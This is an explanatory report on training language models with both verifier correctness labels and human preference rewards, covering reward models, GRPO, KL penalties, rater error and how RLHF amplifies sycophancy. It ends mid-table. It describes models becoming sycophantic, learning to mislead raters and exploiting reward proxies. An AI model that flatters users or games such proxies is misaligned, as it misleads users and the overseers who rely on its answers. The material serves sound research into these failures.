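# Training One Model on Both Correctness Signals and Human Preferences

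## Correctness labels, human preferences and the model trained on both

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents. In a second phase, called post-training, it learns to answer questions and carry out instructions, using judgments of its answers. Most of these judgments are either checks of whether an answer is correct or people's choices of the answer they prefer. Recent general-purpose models with openly published weights learn from both, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, attribute to their complementary strengths. The hard cases are those in which people prefer a wrong answer to a correct one, because a model cannot then satisfy both the correctness check and the preference.

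### What each label records

A correctness label is a judgment that an answer is right or wrong, made against a reference answer, a test or a proof. The program or model that returns the label is called a verifier. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives two examples. When a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, a short script extracts its final answer and compares it with 77. When a model is asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the verifier runs its code on inputs with known outputs and returns 1 if every test passes. The second task has no single reference answer, because many programs can pass the tests.

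A preference label records which of two answers a person liked better. That person, the rater, may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user. Approval here means how favourably a rater judges an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Developers collect preferences because, as Lambert puts it, nobody can write down precisely what people want from an answer. For example, most people can read two explanations of opportunity cost and pick one, even though no script can grade an explanation for clarity.

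*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its title with the textbook, gives a real example of a preference pair. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. A verifier that had the correct name would have scored the first answer 0 and the second 1. The preference label agrees with those scores, but nobody can tell from it whether the user preferred the second answer for the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply.

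This ambiguity is general. Wang and colleagues note that the top-voted comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest one, while on StackExchange's mathematics site it tends to be the most correct. Votes from the two sites look the same as data. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's book, adds that preferences drift over time, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular when the matter is complex, so that a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

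Correctness labels are clearer than human preferences but much narrower. They exist only where someone can build a check, and they cover only whether the answer is correct. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses code repair as its example: training on correctness alone ignores how a human programmer would structure the fix, while training on human examples produces small, natural edits that do not reliably work. A check on the final answer also gives full credit to bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

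Verifiers also make mistakes, and some reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 180 minutes when the reference answer is 3 hours. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases in which a widely used rule-based checker and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference, and o3 was right in 94% of them. Because the sample includes only disagreements, it doesn't show the checker's overall error rate, but it is reason enough to treat correctness labels as fallible.

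### Four answers to one question

In a hypothetical example, four answers to the same question differ in whether they are right and in how well they read. The rater cannot check whether they are right, so judges them largely by the writing. The rater's preferences can therefore conflict with the correctness labels.

| Answer | Correctness | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 1 | 0.4 |
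| Correct and fluent | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wrong and fluent | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong and plain | 0 | 0.2 |

Approval is some evidence of correctness here, since the correct answers have an average approval of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.55, but the answer with the highest approval of the four is wrong.

### From pairwise choices to a score

Training calls for scores on far more answers than people can read, so developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices. This is the reward model. It usually starts as a language model, and developers replace the part that outputs the next word with a part that outputs one number. At first the number means nothing. The preference labels give it meaning by way of a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, then

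P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

Fitting the model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training program computes a loss, −ln P, where P is the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. Each adjustment raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and the effect is strongest when the current scores rank the rejected answer higher.

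The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert notes. A score of −14.5, an example from Wang and colleagues, is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt, unlike a verifier's score of 1, which means the same thing for every prompt.

If the approval figures in the table were the scores, raters would pick the wrong, fluent answer over the correct, plain one 62% of the time and over the correct, fluent one 52% of the time. A reward model that fitted those choices perfectly would rank the wrong answer first. This ranking would not be a fitting error, because the reference answer isn't used in fitting.

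### How a reward changes the model

The language model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers, which reinforcement learning changes in repeated rounds. In each round, the policy generates new answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable.

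In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model fitted to preference labels scores the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses a verifier, which typically returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The rest of the training process is largely the same.

"Above average" needs a definition, and a popular one is group normalisation. It comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. The policy produces several answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward becomes

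advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With correctness as the reward, the four rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the two correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. With approval as the reward, the mean is 0.575 and the standard deviation is about 0.29. The wrong but fluent answer then gets +1.14 and the correct but plain one gets −0.61, so training makes a correct answer less likely.

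If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every deviation is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. After dividing by the spread, a correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only correct one in eight, compared with 1 if four in eight are correct. Lambert reports a proposal to drop the division because it gives more weight to such lopsided groups, and the objection that a rare success on a hard problem may be the one most worth learning from.

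RLHF normally includes a brake as well. A reward model is reliable only near the kind of answers it was fitted on, and a policy that chases its scores without limit can end in repeated phrases, sudden changes of language or fluent mathematics with absurd results. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model and maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows quickly when the policy favours answers that the starting model would hardly ever give. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting model. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular form of restraint in RLHF as of 2026, whereas many RLVR set-ups switch it off.

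The best policy under this objective can be computed exactly by multiplying each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescaling the products to add up to 1. The results below assume that the starting model gives the four answers equal probability and that β is 0.2.

| Answer | Advantage, correctness reward | Advantage, approval reward | Final share, correctness reward | Final share, approval reward |
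|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | +1.00 | −0.61 | 49.7% | 4.8% |
| Correct and fluent | +1.00 | +0.79 | 49.7% | 35.3% |
| Wrong and fluent | −1.00 | +1.14 | 0.3% | 58.2% |
| Wrong and plain | −1.00 | −1.31 | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Training on correctness nearly eliminates wrong answers and leaves the policy equally likely to give plain and fluent ones. Training on approval almost eliminates plain answers, and the share of correct answers falls from 50% to 40%. With β at 1, the same approval reward would have left that share at just over 50%. As β approaches zero, correct answers disappear, because the policy gives only the best-liked answer, which is wrong. Lowering β increases optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or selection pushes the policy towards high-reward answers. The penalty slows movement towards whatever the reward favours, whether good or bad.

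### True correctness, the rater's verdict and the training score

The calculation above used the approval column as the reward. In practice, training maximises an automatic score rather than the raters' approval itself. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses three symbols for the quantities involved: R* for what the developer really wants, such as a correct program; R^human for the verdict of a person with limited time; and R^train for the automatic score.

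Wen and colleagues' programming experiment had all three. A program counted as truly correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for its problem, 34 on average. The human verdicts came from students who had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. In a pilot study, evaluators like these had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so for the training score they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests. Human verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63 (1 would be perfect agreement). The training score predicted them better than true correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49.

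That training score was a program running tests, like a verifier, but its purpose was to imitate raters. Conversely, developers can train a model on correct and incorrect solutions so that its output estimates the chance that an answer is right. Whether a score comes from a rule or a neural network does not determine which quantity it estimates. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly groups learned reward models, rule-based checks and language-model judges together as proxies.

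### Where the two signals meet

A developer who wants one model to be both correct and well liked can bring the signals together at several points.

- In one set of labels. A rater who picks the better answer overall has already merged correctness with everything else. A language-model judge does likewise when its instructions ask for a single score covering a correct reply and clear reasoning.
- In one summed reward. The developer scores correctness and approval separately and trains on a weighted total, for instance R = w × correctness + v × approval. Lambert mentions the option for RLVR, although most set-ups for mathematics and code use the verifier alone, and the choice of weights can decide whether a wrong answer outscores a right one.
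- In one model trained on different tasks. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for images and text whose developers used verifiers wherever a task had a known answer, and learned preference models, with penalties for unsafe or unreliable output, for open-ended writing.
- In successive training stages. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, trains first on about a million preference pairs and afterwards runs RLVR on about 10,000 prompts.

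In practice, developers combine these methods. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, went through a long run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and later a final stage that mixed verifiable problems with preference rewards on general requests. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialists and then teach a single model to reproduce them all. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

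### Sycophancy and ordinary error

Sycophancy is endorsing a user's stated or implied belief when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. A popular older definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is favoring answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Including sound judgment extends this to cases with no single fact to look up. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) adopts a typology that includes agreeing with false claims, agreeing uncritically with a user's reasoning, and aligning with a user's emotional state.

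A wrong answer that matches the user's belief isn't necessarily sycophantic. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user says that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model agrees. If the model answers 6 when no opinion is given, the user's belief has changed its answer, but if it answers 5 either way, the problem is its arithmetic. Distinguishing these cases requires asking the question both with and without the user's belief. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) makes this comparison using mistaken beliefs, and counts a change from correct or uncertain to incorrect as sycophancy. It also analyses changes from correct to uncertain, where the model drops a right answer without endorsing a wrong one.

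*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) scores how much a user's leaning changes the position a model takes. It divides how often the model takes a position when the user leans towards it by how often the model takes that position when the user leans away, then takes the logarithm. If the two rates are 80% and 40%, the score is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A model that ignores the user's leaning scores zero. Because the method needs no correct answer, it works on moral disputes and matters of taste, but it cannot show that a swayed answer is false.

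A change of mind may also be justified. *Pander Score* (2026) counts only the part of a model's support for a claim that follows the user's apparent stance and is not explained by new evidence from the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a revision by the support available when the model makes it, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. In their tests, when the user endorsed a position, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When a source described as trustworthy endorsed the position, the figures were 27% and 98%, so a model can have a low rate of sycophancy because it rarely changes its position, even when it has good reason to.

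The definition used here refers only to behaviour, not to a wish to please, because the same experiments leave the cause open. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. This is evidence against the idea that the models were adjusting to an audience, but it may be weak, because both prompts also said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The result also doesn't show where the tendency came from, since preference labels could have helped form a habit that persists even when no approval is on offer.

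## What raters prefer when they cannot check the answer

A rater who prefers a wrong answer has either missed the error or seen it and liked the answer anyway. A simple model of one comparison shows how much depends on missing it. The rater reads a correct, plain answer next to a wrong, fluent one. With probability d the rater spots the error and picks the correct answer. Otherwise the rater goes by the writing and picks the more fluent answer with probability q. The wrong answer therefore wins with probability

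(1 − d) × q

If d is 0.3 and q is 0.8, 30% of raters catch the error, and another 14% miss it but choose the plain answer anyway. The remaining 56% (0.7 × 0.8), a majority, choose the wrong answer.

Developers can ask several people to compare the same pair of answers and keep the majority's choice. Voting averages out random mistakes, but here most raters choose the wrong answer. With five independent raters, the wrong answer wins the vote 61% of the time, with 25 it wins 73% and with 101 it wins 89%. If d were 0.6, a single rater would choose the wrong answer 32% of the time, and a vote of 25 would cut that to 3%. For q = 0.8, adding raters makes the wrong result more likely whenever d is below 0.375. Real raters aren't fully independent, since people who share a misconception miss the same errors, so extra votes change the result less, whether for better or worse.

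Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help either. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a wrong answer that wins 56% of comparisons against the correct one gets a score 0.24 points higher, and more data only makes the estimate of that lead more precise.

### How many errors raters notice

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) investigates what a single overall score captures. The raters were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. They judged 900 answers to requests to summarise a news article, write a product description or explain how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and people wrote the rest. One group of raters marked each answer for ten types of error, including refusal, irrelevance, repetition and factual error. A separate group, who never saw that list, scored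 the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the error marks. The weight of an error type is the expected drop in score when that error is present and the other marks stay the same. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's material also lowered it, but by much less. Four of the ten error types had zero weight, but these errors appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, so the data could hardly have shown an effect.

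A low weight for factual errors could mean that the people giving overall scores care little about them or that they didn't notice them. A follow-up experiment by Hosking and colleagues makes the second explanation more plausible. They gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously and uncertainly or with authority. They also checked 300 examples of each error type themselves, because a change of tone might change how many real errors an answer contains.

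| Hidden instruction | Answers the crowd marked as factually wrong | Answers the authors marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd raters and the authors ranked the three tones in opposite orders by number of errors. The raters found the most errors in the cautious answers, which had the fewest, perhaps because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. They found the fewest in the assertive answers, which had the most. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught only about a fifth of the factual errors in ordinary answers, a little over half in cautious ones and one in eleven in assertive ones.

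These figures combine several people's marks, so they don't give d directly. In the study's main set-up, four people marked each answer, the majority decided, and a tie counted as half. Four raters who each spot 30% of errors would together spot about 22% under that rule, close to the observed fifth. A d of 0.3 is therefore realistic for the ordinary answers in this study, but too high for the assertive ones. The estimate is rough because the researchers checked only a subset and concede that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased.

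In some pairs in the first experiment, one of the two answers was the same model's response to a different prompt, like an accurate recipe placed under a question about bicycle repair. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although their instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Being off-topic does not make an answer less accurate, so the raters' poor overall impression had affected their judgment of accuracy. A separate question about accuracy therefore does not fully isolate accuracy.

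Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores (0.68). This alone doesn't establish causation, since good answers may simply sound more confident. The hidden instructions are better evidence, because asking for assertive writing raised perceived quality slightly and asking for caution produced the lowest-rated answers.

The models in this study date from 2023 and had between 6 and 52 billion parameters, so their error rates are now only of historical interest. The findings about raters may still apply, because a stronger model's remaining errors are probably harder for an ordinary reader to catch.

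### Formatting, expertise and search

Newer work confirms that presentation matters, though it has little effect on the overall ranking of models. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons from Compar:IA, a public French site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Bold type had the strongest association with winning, about twice that of headers and nearly three times that of lists. Adjusting the ratings for formatting moved 87 of 116 models by a statistically significant amount, but the adjusted and unadjusted ratings still correlated at 0.985.

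With that many votes, even very small effects reach statistical significance. A model that uses bold type may also organise its material better, so some of the "formatting effect" may be a preference for real quality.

A smaller study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), comes closer to holding content fixed. Participants judged an AI's and a human's annotations of ableist language. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with both at similar rates, about 72%. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's set, 23.4% preferred the human's, and the rest had no preference. The researchers attribute the gap to style and structure. That is a reasonable interpretation, but agreement with an annotation is an opinion, so similar agreement rates do not show that the two sets were equally correct.

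Training in the subject ought to raise d, but a trained rater's overall preference may still differ from their judgment of correctness. In *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026), two graduate students with Vietnamese legal training judged four systems' answers to 27 questions. They rated one system highest for completeness, factual grounding and legal correctness, but preferred another when they ranked the answers as wholes. The researchers did not record why, and with two raters and 27 questions the reversal could be due to chance.

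The evidence on search is weaker still. Hosking and colleagues told their error raters to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but the raters still missed most of the errors, probably because they spent too little time on each answer. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, which works out at under three minutes to read two answers and check both for every type of error. Few people can verify a how-to guide in that time. The experiment had no matching group without search, so it cannot show how much searching helped, but it does show that letting raters search does not ensure that answers are properly checked.

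### Agreement with the user's beliefs

Raters may also favour an answer because it sides with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 pairs from a preference dataset that Anthropic had published, known as HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more assertive and which agreed better with what the user believed. Each comparison became a number φ, which was +1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if B did and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores written as a weighted sum of these features:

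s(A) − s(B) = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each α is the weight of one feature. The fitted formula predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature raised or lowered the probability that raters preferred a response by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences consistently had one of the strongest effects, although assertive wording had a stronger one in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised the probability. The analysis adds the weighted features together, so agreement and truthfulness reinforce each other when the user is right and offset each other when the user is wrong.

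However, the agreement feature gives the same +1 to an answer that respects a request for vegetarian recipes and to one that endorses a false belief about vaccines, though only the second is sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta separated such cases. They had a language model grade, on a seven-step scale, how far each answer validated the user, and label whether the user's claim was valid. In a validation test, the grader matched the human majority on 92% of items. The table gives their results for three datasets. The gap is the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more validating answer minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one.

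| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowd workers acting as the user | Users of a public site | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred answer more validating | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally validating | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less validating | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
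| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak and argue that it undermines the simple story that annotators generally reward flattery. That is fair for Community Alignment, but in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena the preference looks weak partly because many pairs were tied on validation. When one answer was more validating, it won about 59% of the time in both datasets. In HH-RLHF the preference was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, so much of what Sharma and colleagues measured may have been appropriate agreement. Chatbot Arena showed the opposite pattern, with visitors favouring validation most where it was least deserved.

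The datasets differ in their prompts, models and raters, so we cannot attribute the contrast to the instructions alone. Still, it is evidence against treating a preference for agreement as a fixed human trait. High stakes also had opposite effects in the two datasets, raising the gap from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and lowering it from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a more direct test, using 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed. To make the agreeing answer as persuasive as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

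This test was deliberately hard, and at the top level of difficulty the answer key is open to argument. One listed misconception is that learning music boosts thinking, and the researchers admit that some entries may be true. Still, the result is in the direction that the error-spotting model predicts when d falls. Sharma and colleagues propose combining the judgments of more people, but the result limits this remedy. Pooling helps when most raters would reject a misconception on their own and does harm otherwise.

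The reward model used to train Claude 2, which Anthropic fitted partly to human preferences, scored a persuasive response that agreed with a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeing response scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions, and less often for the others.

### When the user is the rater

The crowd workers in the misconception test were judging an answer addressed to someone else, but a user who rates a chatbot's reply has a stake in it and will have trouble spotting an error that repeats their own belief. If d falls to 0.1 and q stays at 0.8, the user will prefer the wrong answer 72% of the time.

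In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report three preregistered experiments on people in roughly this position, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either affirmed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to approve or to disapprove.

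| Effect of the affirming reply | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Rated quality, 1 to 7 | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning, 1 to 7 | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right, 1 to 7 | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |

People who received affirmation rated the reply's quality about 9 to 15% higher and were more willing to come back. They also reported more trust in the adviser's competence and integrity. A warm, informal tone made no significant difference to rated quality, so friendliness alone does not explain the appeal of affirming replies. Participants gave higher ratings when told that a human had written the reply, but affirmation had much the same effect on their sense of being right whoever they thought had written it. *A Rational Analysis of the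 Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which participants similarly trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

Accounts of the research differ on its size because many rely on the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which contains only two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants. It also gives the instructions for the live chat, which required the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Presumably some participants had behaved well and gave low marks to an unfair attack. The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may be dislike of condemnation. The live chat also had no outside verdict on who was right. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because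 the disapproving reply matched the forum's judgment.

Each participant also rated a single reply instead of choosing between two, so the experiments don't measure how often an affirming answer would beat a critical one in a preference dataset. They do show that people tend to see replies that flatter them as better, which is a reason for developers to be careful when training on users' ratings.

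### Taste or false belief

The model so far assumes that anyone who spots the error picks the correct answer. Some people won't. A reader may know that a date in a story is wrong and still enjoy the story more. Let t be the probability that a rater who has spotted the error chooses the wrong answer anyway. It then wins with probability

(1 − d) × q + d × t

Very different groups of raters can produce the same 56%.

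| Raters | d | q | t | Wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most miss the error; those who see it reject the answer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 56% |
| Half see the error; a third of those don't mind it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 56% |
| Everyone sees the error; a small majority prefers the answer regardless | 1 | – | 0.56 | 56% |

Preference labels supply one number for an equation with three unknowns, so more labels of the same kind cannot separate them. But the cases call for different responses. The raters in the top row would change their minds if someone told them the facts, so training on their labels teaches the policy something they would not endorse. The raters in the bottom row already know the facts, and their labels reflect their taste, which a developer might want to respect in fiction and overrule in medical advice.

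To separate the two, a researcher can tell raters which answer is wrong and ask them again. This makes d equal to 1, so the share who still choose the wrong answer is an estimate of t. If the share fell from 56% to 10%, false belief would account for most of the original preference. The estimate would be somewhat low, because some raters would feel obliged to pick the answer just identified as correct.

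*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a protocol in which raters with at least a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical field see the reference answer beside the two candidates. They must put correctness first, may consider length, fluency and formatting only to break a tie, and can declare a tie or say that they cannot judge. This removes most of the influence of raters' false beliefs and, by design, most of the influence of their taste. But it requires a reference answer, which is not available for the requests where developers rely on preferences most.

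Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the people who had just checked the answers for errors. These scores tracked the error marks more closely than scores from the group that had not checked. They attribute this to priming, but part of the effect may arise because two judgments of an answer usually agree more when the same person makes both.

In the preprint's flattery experiments, participants described the affirming chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one. People who knowingly chose flattery would be unlikely to call it an honest assessment, so false belief probably helps explain the preference. The participants' open-ended comments are too imprecise to show how much it contributed.

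### What preferences still reveal about quality

Preference labels are still useful. Raters recognised a misplaced answer almost every time. They rewarded truthfulness as well as agreement, and usually preferred a well-explained correction to a persuasive falsehood. Even the hurried judgments in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment correlated fairly well with correctness.

Training on preference data can even reduce how much a reward model rewards style. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared an open reward model before and after training on data that included HH-RLHF. They estimated how many points each version added for a given feature, with the other features held constant. The estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the estimate for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later version still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs. When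 both versions disagreed with the human choice, a separate language model agreed with that choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% when both versions agreed with it. Some of those human labels were probably noise, which averages out, unlike a mistake that raters share.

The error-spotting model can account for both the encouraging and the discouraging findings, because the more fluent answer is usually also the correct one. Suppose a rater spots the error with probability d = 0.3 and otherwise picks the more fluent answer with probability q = 0.8. When the correct answer is more fluent, the rater picks it with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 86%. When the wrong answer is more fluent, the rater picks the correct one only 44% of the time. If the correct answer is more fluent in 70% of pairs, 73% of the labels are right overall. A developer who checked a random sample of labels would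 see roughly that overall accuracy, and would have to sort the pairs by fluency to discover that it drops to 44% when the wrong answer is more fluent.

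## How a reward learned from mistaken raters produces agreement

When a user states a false belief, an answer can agree with it or correct it. Suppose raters who compare one answer of each kind choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. A policy trained on their choices may agree far more or far less often than that, depending on how often the starting model agreed and how strongly training optimizes the learned reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the relationship in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They assumed a reward model fitted to unlimited preference labels and a policy that reaches the exact optimum, both of which real training only approximates.

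### From a 60% preference to 65% agreement

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference for the agreeing answer means its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. This gap is the reward tilt, the average reward of answers that agree with a user's false belief minus the average reward of answers that correct it.

Training then multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results, as in the earlier example with four answers. Shapira and colleagues define β as the reciprocal of the β in that example, so a larger β here means more optimisation pressure, and their β = 5 is the same setting as the earlier β = 0.2.

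The odds of agreement are the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of correcting. Every agreeing answer has a reward 0.405 higher than a correcting one, so training multiplies these odds by e^(0.405β), or 1.5^β. A starting model that agrees 20% of the time has odds of 0.25. At β = 5 the multiplier is 7.59, so the odds become 1.90 and the policy agrees about 65% of the time. With the same 60% rater preference, it would agree 27% of the time at β = 1 and 94% at β = 10.

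### Why a confident starting model barely shifts

Shapira and colleagues express the change as a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, and let w be the answer's weight, e^(β × reward). After reweighting, the average of g is the old average of g × w divided by the old average of w. Subtracting the original average of g leaves

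change in agreement = Cov(g, w) / average of w

with everything on the right computed over the starting model's answers. The covariance is the average of g × w minus the product of the two separate averages. If correcting answers have weight 1 and agreeing ones 7.59, the average weight is 2.32 and the average of g × w is 1.52. The covariance is then 1.52 − 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.055. Dividing by 2.32 gives a rise of 45.5 percentage points, which takes agreement from 20% to the 65% found above.

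Because g is only ever 0 or 1, the same result can be written as

change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / average of w

where p is the starting probability of agreeing, m₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers and m₀ that of correcting answers. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always corrects the user, so such a model hardly moves. At β = 5, a model that agrees 0.1% of the time ends at 0.8%.

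Shapira and colleagues say that confidence of this kind effectively eliminates the amplification. That holds when p is very close to zero, but the odds of agreement still grow by the same factor of 7.59, so a model that agrees in 1 of 100 answers ends up agreeing in about 1 of 14. The model must also stay confident after the user's remark. It may answer a neutral question correctly every time and still have a p of 20% once the user has stated a false belief.

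### What the raters' choices determine

Under weak pressure the formula simplifies, and the change is approximately β × p(1 − p) × reward tilt. The sign of the tilt then decides whether agreement rises or falls. To trace the tilt back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues consider only mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting answer. A comparison between two agreeing answers doesn't directly say anything about agreement against correction. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. The bias statistic is

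B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P))

B equals the reward tilt if some set of scores reproduces the raters' choices exactly through the Bradley–Terry formula. B concerns agreement with whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for users on both sides of a dispute. Balancing a dataset between the two sides does not remove it.

Real choices may not fit the formula. Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt is then at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities for mixed pairs, and all true and fitted probabilities for those pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. If B is 0.405 and these probabilities are all between 10% and 90%, the tilt is still guaranteed to be positive when the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points.

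Larger errors can give the tilt the opposite sign from B. In a constructed case with two agreeing and two correcting answers, raters prefer one agreeing answer to correction D 98% of the time, D to the other correction, C, 94% of the time, and C to the same agreeing answer 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. B is +0.32, but the best-fitting reward has a tilt of −0.07.

Rare strong preferences can reverse the sign even when the formula fits perfectly, because B averages log-odds rather than wins. A 60% preference has log-odds of 0.405, while a 1% preference has log-odds of −4.6. The table applies the results of Shapira and colleagues to three hypothetical cases in which the starting model agrees 20% of the time.

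| Raters' preferences | Reward tilt | Agreement at β = 1 | At β = 2 | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agreeing answer beats every correction 60% of the time | +0.405 | 27% | 36% | 65% |
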